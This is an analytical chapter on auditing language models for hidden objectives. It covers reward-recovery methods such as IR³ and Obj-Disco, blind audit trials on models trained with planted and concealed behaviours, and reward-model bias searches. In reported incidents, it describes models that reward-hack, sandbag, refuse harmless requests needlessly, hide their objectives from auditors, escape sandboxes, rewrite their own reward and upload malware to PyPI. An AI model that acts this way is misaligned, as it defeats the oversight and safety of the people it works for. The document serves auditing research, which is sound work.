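An auditor who fits a separate weight on cheating already suspects that the model cheats. Usually the auditor has no such suspicion and must find which properties of a response raise the recovered reward, describe them in words and check that the descriptions are accurate. Two methods published in 2026 attempt this. IR³, whose contrastive fitting method was described earlier, splits the fitted reward network into features. Obj-Disco uses a language model to propose objectives in plain English, then measures how well they explain a reward's scores.

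### From a reward network to a scorecard

The IR³ reward network turns the response into a list of numbers, $h$. In its last step, it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on $h$. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each $h$ as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as hedging.

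Because the last step is linear, rewriting $h$ in this way also splits up the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)\approx c+\sum_i \omega_i\, f_i(x,y),\qquad \omega_i=w\cdot d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is on the response, $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the dictionary, $w$ holds the network's final weights and $c$ is a constant. The autoencoder's training penalises errors in the reward as well as errors in $h$, so the dictionary tends to keep whatever affects the reward. Each feature's contribution to the reward can then be read separately. For example, a response with a reward of 1.5 might get 0.9 for step-by-step advice, 0.8 for restating the question and −0.2 for slang.

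The dictionary is too large to read through, so IR³ uses examples to pick out the suspicious features. The auditor supplies a set of hacked responses, which earn a high reward but behave badly. For each feature, IR³ compares its average contribution on these responses, $\bar H_i$, with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contribution on the autoencoder's training data:

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

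IR³ flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question is either on or off, and is on in 5% of ordinary responses and 60% of hacked ones. Its $H_i$ is 2.5, so IR³ flags it.

This rule can miss common habits. If an on-off feature is active in more than 20% of ordinary responses, $H_i$ can't reach 2 even if the feature is active in every hacked response. In the business-plan example, the reference model flatters 30% of the time and the tuned model 60%. With four reference responses for every tuned one, flattery appears in 36% of the data, so its $H_i$ can't exceed 1.33. A feature that varies in strength could still pass if it were much stronger in the hacked responses.

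Requiring $\bar H_i$ to be positive can also make IR³ miss an unintended objective. Because the constant for each prompt is arbitrary, the network may have learned a penalty for plain answers instead of a bonus for flattery. The feature for plain answers is then inactive on flattering responses, so its contribution there is zero and IR³ excludes it. An auditor should therefore also look for features with negative weights that activate unusually little on the hacked examples.

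### How well IR³ recovers known rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested the fit on five publicly known rewards, using each to tune Llama-2-7B. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In the paper's introduction, they claim at least 0.89 in every case, but only one of the five reached it. When comparing two responses, the recovered and true rewards gave the same response the higher score 84% to 88% of the time.

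They also shared 89% to 93% of the responses in their top-scoring tenths, where hacking should show up. That overlap is surprisingly large, since normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.89 would share only about 67%. Agreement may really be better among the highest scores, but an auditor shouldn't expect it to be.

Retraining gave more mixed results. The untuned model earned a true reward of 2.15 and the tuned model 4.55. A model retrained on the recovered reward earned 4.41, or 94% of the gain. But its KL divergence from the tuned model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the untuned model, so retraining closed only about half of the gap in behaviour. A model trained only to imitate the tuned model's responses regained 68% of the reward but closed just 3% of the gap, so a model can evidently earn most of the reward without behaving much like the tuned model.

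These divergences are probably averages per token. The untuned model lost 82% of comparisons with the tuned one, and the two would be too similar for that if the divergences covered whole responses. Over a 300-token response, 0.024 per token adds up to about 7, while a log-ratio gap of only 1.2 separated flattery from plain answers in the worked example. The remaining half of the divergence could easily hide an unintended objective. Some of that half may be due to chance, since two training runs on the same reward also produce different models. A second run on the true reward would have shown how much.

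### Whether IR³ was told what to look for

Beigi and colleagues applied the flagging step to three known kinds of hacking: exploiting a synthetic proxy reward, padding answers to make them longer, and refusing harmless requests. The flagged part of the reward separated hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.91 for proxy exploitation, 0.88 for padding and 0.86 for refusals. The AUC was 0.68 to 0.72 using the total proxy reward, and 0.58 to 0.79 using a rule of thumb for each kind. Beigi and colleagues also claim a precision above 90% in the abstract, but that figure isn't in any table, and the average precision across thresholds was 0.78 to 0.84.

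The comparison favours IR³, which had labelled examples of the kind of hacking it was tested on. An ordinary classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. If the classifier did as well, the scorecard might still help explain the hacking, but the detection figures would provide little evidence about the recovered reward.

The auditor gives IR³ roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking. The paper's claim that IR³ finds the signature of each kind of hacking "without being told what to look for" is therefore true only in the sense that nobody described the hacking in words. GPT-4o then names the flagged features by summarising the passages that activate them most. Those passages also come from the hacked examples, so the labels are bound to describe the hacking that the auditor supplied.

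IR³ adds detail. It flagged 22 features for padded answers, in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. It flagged 19 for needless refusals, covering stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. Knowing that a model pads with caveats as well as repetition could help a developer fix the problem. But the developer already knew about the padding, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples limits the method's use on hacking no one anticipated.

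An auditor without labeled examples could still use the scorecard to rank features by their share of the gap in average recovered reward between the tuned and reference models. A feature's share is $\omega_i$ times the difference in its average activity between the two models, and the shares sum to the gap. This ranking would put a common habit like flattery near the top. The auditor would then have to read the leading features and decide which ones the developer wanted. Beigi and colleagues didn't test this approach.

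### When a feature's label is misleading

The paper's permutation test checks that a flagged feature is more active on hacked examples than on random samples of the same size. Passing rules out chance, but a feature that tracks any systematic difference between the two sets will pass. If most of the hacked examples were about cooking, a feature for recipes would pass.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when studying reasoning in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward continuations from a reinforcement learning run. Its features separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none), compared with 0.01 for an autoencoder trained without the reward. But the features mostly captured the form of a completed solution, not the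 quality of the reasoning. An auditor can reduce this risk by pairing each hacked response with an honest one of similar length, topic and completeness.

Beigi and colleagues have better evidence than labels because they intervened on the flagged features. When they retrained the over-cautious model to avoid those features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The flagged features are evidently related to needless refusals. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right ones.

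The features may also change from one autoencoder to the next. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with those of a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the smallest autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. A scorecard can therefore give the right total reward even though its individual lines depend on the training run.

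IR³'s autoencoder receives one list of numbers per response. Five responses to each of 50,000 prompts give 250,000 lists, far fewer than 5 million, although the reward network is also much smaller than Gemma. Ghosh and colleagues cite reassuring evidence that unstable features carry little predictive signal. Still, an auditor should train several autoencoders and report only the features or groups of features that recur across them. A group such as "unnecessary caveats" is more likely to recur than any single feature.

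### Searching for objectives in plain language

Obj-Disco skips the features and searches directly for descriptions. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, assume that the auditor has a series of checkpoints from the training run and can score any response with the training reward. They approximate that reward as a weighted sum of a few objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity". A language model acting as judge scores each response on each objective. The search adds one objective at a time:

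1. Take 100 random prompts and find the 25 on which the current objectives explain the reward worst, averaged over checkpoints.
2. Show a language model, the proposer, how the responses to these prompts changed during training, three prompts at a time, and ask for two objectives of at most ten words each.
3. Have the judge score the responses on every proposed objective, and pick the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
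4. Keep it only if different judge models give similar scores and the average score follows a smooth trend over training.
5. Repeat with the new objective included.

Picking the worst-explained prompts steers the proposer away from objectives it has already found. For example, if length explains most of the reward, the remaining errors will be largest on prompts where something else matters. The main experiments fit the weights with a linear regression that allows no negative values, so an objective that the reward penalises has to appear as its opposite.

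The regression uses the training reward's own scores, so Obj-Disco explains a known reward rather than recovering one from behaviour. It can't help an outsider who has only the model's outputs, and it can't reveal a goal that the reward never favoured, such as the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level. However, the checkpoints keep the search close to the texts the model wrote during training.

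An auditor could try replacing the training reward with a recovered one. Chen and colleagues made a similar substitution for supervised fine-tuning, using the negative of the training loss as the reward. A recovered reward has an unknown constant for each prompt, so the auditor should first subtract each prompt's average score. The search would also explain errors in the recovered reward, so an apparent preference for length might come from the fitting method.

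Chen and colleagues say that Obj-Disco captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. They trained a model on the discovered objectives and divided its average true reward by that of the original tuned model. This ratio includes reward that the untuned model already earned. If the untuned model scores 0.60, the original tuned model 0.80 and the model trained on the discovered objectives 0.72, the ratio is 90%, but the discovered objectives reproduce only 60% of the improvement.

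### How often Obj-Disco finds a misaligned objective

The main safety test used a publicly available reward model for helpfulness and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompts came from a set that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. A reward for helpfulness alone is likely to favour complying with such prompts. Chen and colleagues ran each method 34 times, and a judge model decided whether any of the objectives the method found was misaligned.

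| Method | Trials with a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Fixed list of 15 objectives | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts | 32.4% |
| Fixed list of 3 objectives | 23.5% |
| Repeated proposing and filtering | 20.6% |
| Zero-shot (one request to the proposer) | 0% |

The advantage over zero-shot prompting is large, but the advantage over the list of 15 could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.33$). The benefit of choosing prompts by their errors fell just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.051$). The conference page for *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* describes Obj-Disco as having "consistently caught" the model becoming more permissive about illegal activities, but the method identified nothing misaligned in 14 of the 34 trials. At that rate, three independent runs would identify something misaligned at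 least once about 93% of the time, but they would also produce more false alarms.

The fixed list was a stronger competitor than the paper suggests by calling it manually curated. According to the appendix, a language model proposed the entries after reading sampled responses, and the researchers kept those that passed the usual checks. One entry was "amplify normalization of controversial or offensive content", which a developer writing 15 objectives before training would probably not have thought of. The test therefore doesn't show how a list written before training would compare with open-ended search.

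The 58.8% also depends on the judge, whose instructions list "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal acts" as an example of misalignment. This is almost word for word the paper's main finding. The ranking of methods may well hold, because the same judge assessed them all and was instructed to be conservative. But the judge assessed only the wording of each objective, not whether the reward favoured it, so a method that produced sinister phrases at random would have scored well.

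#### False alarms

The appendices contain no test on models known to be clean, and the closest substitute is a repair experiment. In one trial, Obj-Disco found the objective "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions". Chen and colleagues replaced it with one that discouraged harmful advice, retrained the model and searched again ten times. None of the ten searches produced a misaligned objective. If the rate were still the original 58.8%, ten searches in a row would find none only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the repair clearly had an effect.

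Zero alarms in ten is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The repaired model was also an easy case, because its new reward explicitly discouraged the behaviour the judge was meant to detect. Ordinary harmless rewards would be a better test. The researchers built some for their controlled experiments, from objectives such as thoroughness, ethics and clarity, but they don't report how often the search found something misaligned in them.

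#### Whether people understand the objectives

Obj-Disco illustrates each objective with a few examples of how responses changed during training. In a study with 20 participants, people who saw these examples picked the right objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for people who saw random examples, which is close to chance (25%). The examples help, but people who saw them still chose the wrong objective most of the time, so the examples alone aren't enough for a reviewer to interpret a finding.

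People and the judge also disagree about what the phrases mean. When 15 participants scored responses on the discovered objectives, their scores correlated at 0.50 with the judge's. A weight on "permissiveness" is a weight on whatever the judge scored as permissiveness, so an auditor should read some high-scoring responses before repeating the phrase in a report.

### Objectives that nobody anticipated

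Both methods still depend on someone's expectations, which enter IR³ through the labelled examples and Obj-Disco through the proposer and, less visibly, the prompts. Obj-Disco found permissiveness about crime because the prompts asked about crime, and the same search on cooking questions couldn't have found it. Obj-Disco also looks for prompts with high average errors and deliberately ignores isolated outliers, which is sensible for explaining a reward but unhelpful for finding a rare trigger.

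Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search with fewer prior assumptions. They show a language model some responses with their rewards and ask which attributes go with high scores, without mentioning that the aim is to find flaws. Another model then rewrites responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute $A$ counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average while a judge model likes the response less:

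$$\text{bias}(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with }A})-r(x,y_{\text{without }A})\big]>0$$

The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and tests again. In Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, it found a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions, which a person probably wouldn't have thought to test for. A typo in one sampled response had led to proposals about spelling, then repeated words, then spacing.

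Wang and colleagues also measured what such a search misses. They added artificial preferences to a reward, such as one for answers that open with "Sure", and checked whether the search's first round proposed them. It often did, even when the preference was weak relative to random noise. The share of sampled responses with the attribute mattered much more, because the proposer rarely identified an attribute that nearly all or nearly none of them had. Variations can find some rarer attributes, as they did with the spacing.

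Their method only needs to query a reward, so an auditor could use it on a recovered reward, but some findings would be weaker evidence of a problem. If a training reward scores text with triple spaces higher, that is a real flaw that a model might learn to exploit. The same preference in a recovered reward is more likely to be an artifact of the fit, since neither model wrote text with triple spaces and the fit had no data on it. The auditor should confirm any finding on the tuned model itself.

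Another approach is to learn the features from the differences between responses. To study what human annotators prefer, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of two responses. They had a language model name each of the 32 features and discarded names that failed to predict where the feature was active. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affects annotators' choices, holding length constant. With about four active features per pair, the regression achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also found that users of the chatbot comparison site LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

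As with PARED, an auditor could substitute responses from the tuned and reference models, in this case for the preferred and rejected responses respectively. The regression would then be a Bradley-Terry fit on named features and wouldn't require hacked examples, checkpoints or the training reward. With only 32 features, though, it would mostly find broad differences.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find without a hint | What it tends to miss |
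|---|---|---|---|
| IR³ | Samples from both models and 100 to 500 hacked examples | The components of a known kind of hacking | Other kinds of hacking, and habits that are common everywhere |
| Obj-Disco | Checkpoints and the training reward's scores | Gradual changes that fit in a short phrase | Rare behaviour, and goals that the reward didn't favour |
| Wang and colleagues | A reward to query | Attributes that a rewriter can add or remove | Attributes that almost all or almost no samples have |
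| Movva and colleagues, adapted | Samples from both models | Broad differences between the models | Rare differences, and habits that both models share |

*RewardExplainer* (2026) likewise proposes explanations and filters them with counterfactual responses. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, it named six possible routes to reward hacking, including polished or prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. An auditor could combine the methods by using an open-ended search to find suspected behaviours like these, collecting examples of the ones that hold up, and applying IR³ to those examples to work out what each behaviour consists of.

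### How to treat a small weight

In the trial Chen and colleagues present as representative, Obj-Disco found three objectives: specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), length (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). A reader might conclude from the low weight of the last objective that it hardly matters.

Whether a weight of 0.08 is small depends on how it combines with the other weights. Suppose someone asks for help with a burglary and the judge scores two answers from 0 to 1.

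| Objective | Weight | Refusal | Compliant answer | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, clear advice | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.210 |
| Length | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.135 |
| Permissiveness | 0.08 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| Total | | | | 0.417 |

Permissiveness contributes only 17% of the reward difference, but the full difference favors the compliant answer. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the reference model complies 5% of the time, the permissiveness term alone would raise compliance to 18%, while all three terms together would raise it to more than 99%. The auditor should therefore calculate the total reward gap between acceptable and unacceptable answers on the prompts of concern rather than judge the risk from one weight.

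Compliant answers also tend to be longer and more specific than refusals, so the regression can divide the weight among these features in different ways. That may be why the weights vary so much between trials. One trial put 0.52 on detail about illegal activities, while another put 0.03 on *reducing* endorsement of them. The total reward gap between compliant answers and refusals should vary less, and comparing it across trials would show whether their results really conflict.

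As with rare triggers, a weight near zero can hide a strong preference on a narrow kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that adding a list to a response changed Skywork's reward by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 when users asked for a how-to guide. An auditor should refit the weight on the prompts where the behaviour could do harm. Movva and colleagues usefully report how often a feature occurs as well as its effect. In one dataset, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, and the feature appears in 9% of pairs.

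However, the weight of 0.08 could be noise. Because the regression allows no negative weights, an objective with no effect will still get a positive weight about half the time, and Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for individual weights. The auditor can test the finding with Wang and colleagues' method, which is to rewrite new responses to be more or less permissive while keeping length and detail constant, then score both versions. Wang and colleagues used three different rewriting models, corrected for the number of attributes tested, and then repeated the test on prompts they had set aside. Of the 17 biases that reached this last stage, 10 passed.

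If permissiveness passes too, the auditor still has to check the tuned model, since a model may never learn a preference in its reward. The auditor can give the tuned and reference models the same illegal requests and compare how often they comply. Even if the rates are the same, the reward needs correcting before anyone trains on it again.

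## Tests on planted objectives and what would count as proof

An auditor can check a suspicious term in a recovered reward by running the tuned model, but can't do this for an objective the search missed. To find out how often audits miss something, researchers plant an objective in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

### Blind trials

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

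Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed. This is weak evidence that access matters, because even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one without it.

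Human auditors can't repeat a trial once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead and gives it 56 models to investigate. Each is a copy of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The models learned their behaviour either from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. They often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by having them imitate rewritten replies or with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions. Combining the two sources of training data with the two ways of preventing confessions gives four models for each behaviour.

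The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and may have one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and another model decides whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, with 16 runs of each on every model. These are six of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
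| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper model helps a lot because it supplies many varied prompts. Without it, the top three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

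The agent's success rate varied widely with how the model was trained, which the averages don't show. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and then imitated rewritten replies. On models that had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer doesn't know which group its model resembles.

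Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier, because an auditor who had seen the published list of 14 behaviours could name any ten of them and be right for about 71% of the models without questioning any model. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. The researchers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including one of the two they present as case studies, so the results on those 12 may be somewhat inflated.

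Some trials allow for models with no planted behaviour. The instructions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tell a blind AI auditor that a model may have a planted behaviour, and let it answer that there is none. But they also tell it to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which will tend to make it report a planted behaviour in doubtful cases. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used untrained models as controls and found that auditors who didn't know whom a model secretly favoured could hardly tell the trained models from the controls.

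### Adding reward recovery to a trial

None of these trials included reward recovery. AuditBench comes closest with its sparse autoencoders and activation readers, but none of its 13 set-ups fits a reward to the model's behaviour. The detection rates for IR³ and Obj-Disco come from tests that their developers ran without blind auditors. There is therefore no direct evidence that reward recovery helps an auditor find an objective that other tools would miss.

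AuditBench would be a convenient source of such evidence, because its models are public and all start from the same reference model, so anyone can compute their log-ratios. But training changed more than the planted behaviour. The conversation-trained models learned from text written by a Claude model, including 3,000 ordinary chats, so a reward fitted to one of them would probably favour Claude's style. All 56 models also learned to be reluctant to discuss hidden behaviours, and the reward might reflect that too.

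An auditor could remove much of this by comparing a model with its siblings, the 13 models that went through the same training with other behaviours. If $\pi_i$ is the model under audit, the adjusted score is

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{13}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\frac{\pi_j(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This adjustment removes whatever all 14 models learned to the same degree. A real audit has no sibling models, so a trial should report results with and without the adjustment. Only the unadjusted results would indicate how well the method would work before a release.

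Some of the 14 behaviours would also be harder to recover than others. Flattery affects most replies, so it should appear in almost any fitted reward. Favouring Anthropic researchers appears only if some prompts come from Anthropic researchers. In AuditBench, the agent usually missed this behaviour in ordinary chat. When it could have the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different labs. An auditor could generate prompts the same way before fitting a reward.

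An auditor with a correct reward might still write an incorrect report. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests in a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agents also read summaries that accurately described a model becoming more and more excitable as a conversation goes on, but concluded that the model was sycophantic. A trial should therefore score the auditor's final report as well as the recovered reward.

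### Planted and natural objectives

A planted objective usually starts as a sentence that a researcher wrote, whereas a natural one emerges from training without anyone choosing it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a training reward reduces a complicated aim to a simple score, and so gives the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. The resulting objective may be spread over many habits and have no short description, which makes it harder to find and makes a trial harder to score.

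Sheshadri and colleagues expect their models to be easier to audit than natural cases in one respect, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. But the models may also be harder to audit because they learned to hide what they do, which a model with a natural objective might not have done.

The training method also matters when testing reward recovery. The AuditBench models learned their behaviours by imitation, so an auditor could recover only a summary of their behaviour, not a reward. Results on them, good or bad, wouldn't prove whether a recovery method works on models trained by reinforcement learning. The model in the trial by Marks and colleagues is a better test because its objective concerned rewards. An auditor could describe the 47 biases that model had practised by fitting a separate weight to each, but would need a more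 general description to predict the other five.

In August 2026 Anthropic produced an objective that was between planted and natural, because the researchers chose the flaws in the training but not the behaviour that would result. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the company trained a model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments in which reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack outside systems and rewrite its own reward function. The model had shown no comparable behaviour before this training, and neither did Anthropic's released models.

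A trial could use the earlier version as the reference model and the released models as controls. The case would also test the choice of prompts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model was no worse than the normal version on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A reward fitted to ordinary requests would look harmless, so the auditor would have to think of adding a grader to the prompts.

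### A decisive trial

To show that reward recovery works as an audit, it has to find objectives that auditors don't know about, stay quiet about clean models, and do both better than cheaper tools. A trial could test this as follows:

1. A neutral team prepares 100 models with planted objectives and 100 clean ones, and gives each to the auditors in random order with its reference model.
2. Auditors know that some models are clean but not how many. They work with reward recovery or with a rival tool, and all have the same access and the same budget of samples, computing and time.
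3. For each model, they state the probability that it has a planted objective, describe the objective in one or two sentences, and predict how the model will respond to a set of new prompts.
4. They submit all this before anyone runs the new prompts.
5. For a third of the planted models, the objective never shows on the prompts that the auditors receive at the start.

The neutral team chooses the cases so that nobody with a stake in a tool does. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) uses this arrangement for a related problem. One researcher carries out projects honestly or sabotages them, auditors examine a single record without knowing whether the project was sabotaged, and a separate team selects the research questions, sets the budgets and rules on disputes.

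The clean models need as much training as the planted ones, but on harmless material. Otherwise an auditor could score well by noticing that a model has been fine-tuned. Some clean models should learn ordinary preferences, such as thoroughness, to expose any search method that flags every preference as sinister. Base models also have quirks, so auditors may report real problems that nobody planted. The neutral team should test the model for each reported problem that wasn't planted, and count it as a false alarm only if the behaviour is absent.

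The planted objectives should be new and unpublished, and at least half of the models should learn theirs from a flawed reward, as the model trained on Anthropic's 80 environments did. Researchers should not tune a tool on any model that counts towards the result.

Equal budgets matter because reward recovery uses a lot of data, about 50,000 pairs of responses for IR³. A language model that read a large share of those pairs and listed the differences might find the objective without a recovered reward. The comparison should include that method, AuditBench's text completion with a helper, and sorting responses by log-ratio and reading the extreme ones.

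The trial should compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, since any tool can detect more by raising the alarm more often. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) does this for AI auditors that read records of agents at work. With false alarms on 5% of records without misbehaviour, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). These rates would be harder to reach when auditing a whole model, because the auditor has to elicit the misbehaviour first, whereas any misbehaviour in the study was already in the records.

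#### Scoring the predictions

The predictions test whether a recovered reward holds beyond the data used to recover it, which a correct verbal description doesn't establish. The Brier score is a suitable measure, with lower scores being better. In the running example, the model agrees with mistaken users 62% of the time. Suppose the users were right in all the audit prompts but are wrong in the new ones.

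| Forecast of agreement | Where it comes from | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | The true reward weights, 1 and 1.5 | 0.236 |
| 50% | A recovered reward with equal weights | 0.250 |
| 50% | The assumption that training changed nothing | 0.250 |
| 92% | The model's behaviour on the audit prompts | 0.326 |

The recovered reward with equal weights does better than the crude method of copying earlier behaviour, but only as well as assuming that training had no effect. An auditor who compared it with just one of these baselines could badly misjudge how well it works.

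The planted models whose objective never shows on the supplied prompts test whether auditors report their uncertainty honestly. Auditors may write their own prompts, and some will find one that reveals the objective. Those who don't can still do well by giving an honest probability that the model has a planted objective. If 50% of the models have one and an auditor finds nothing after a narrow search, a stated risk of 35% may be reasonable, but 1% would be reckless. A method that confidently declares these models clean is dangerous even if it detects every other planted objective.

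#### The number of models

Small trials leave a lot of room for luck. If an audit misses none of $n$ planted models, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an audit finds the planted objective in all 20 test models, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 14%. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 models with no misses, 93 with one miss, or 124 with two. These figures assume that the cases are independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and if an audit always found or missed all four versions of a behaviour together, a perfect score would give a bound of 19%.

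Comparing two tools takes more models with planted objectives. A trial needs roughly 100 per tool to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a tool that detects 60% of objectives and one that detects 40%. It may need fewer if it tests both tools on the same models and they tend to fail on the same ones. If an audit detected 60 of 100 planted objectives, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 50% to 69%.

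Even a good result would apply only to objectives like the planted ones. Natural cases are scarcer, but a few are now well documented.

### A retrospective test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

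Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs. When Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke the model, so the rate in real use would probably be lower. Still, this looks like the problem of rare triggers described earlier.

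In a retrospective test, auditors would receive the pre-release version of a model, its reference model and the prompts available at the time. They would recover a reward, use it to predict how the model would behave in the conditions of the later incidents, and compare their predictions with what happened. Anthropic's follow-up experiments provide some specific results to test against. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. A faithful reward should therefore have a substantial term for authorisation in Opus 4.7 and only a weak term for ordinary signs of reality in Mythos 5.

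Anthropic also ran eight released models through two of its simulations:

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly 0. If an auditor gave each model a single weight for recklessness, the order couldn't match both columns, however well the reward fitted the data. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests order its models, so some of the mismatch may be noise. But a reward that predicted both columns would be impressive. That is much less likely to happen by luck than picking out Mythos 5 as the worst in the hacking exercise, which a random guess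 would do one time in eight.

The most useful case may be a pair of Mythos 5 versions that Anthropic trained but did not make public at the time. One was trained in environments that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. The other was trained without those environments and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on the company's alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released it because staff found it more usable, and now considers removing those environments a mistake. An auditor could compute the log-ratio between the two versions on tasks with no legitimate solution, to find out whether it would have given a clearer warning than the evaluations did.

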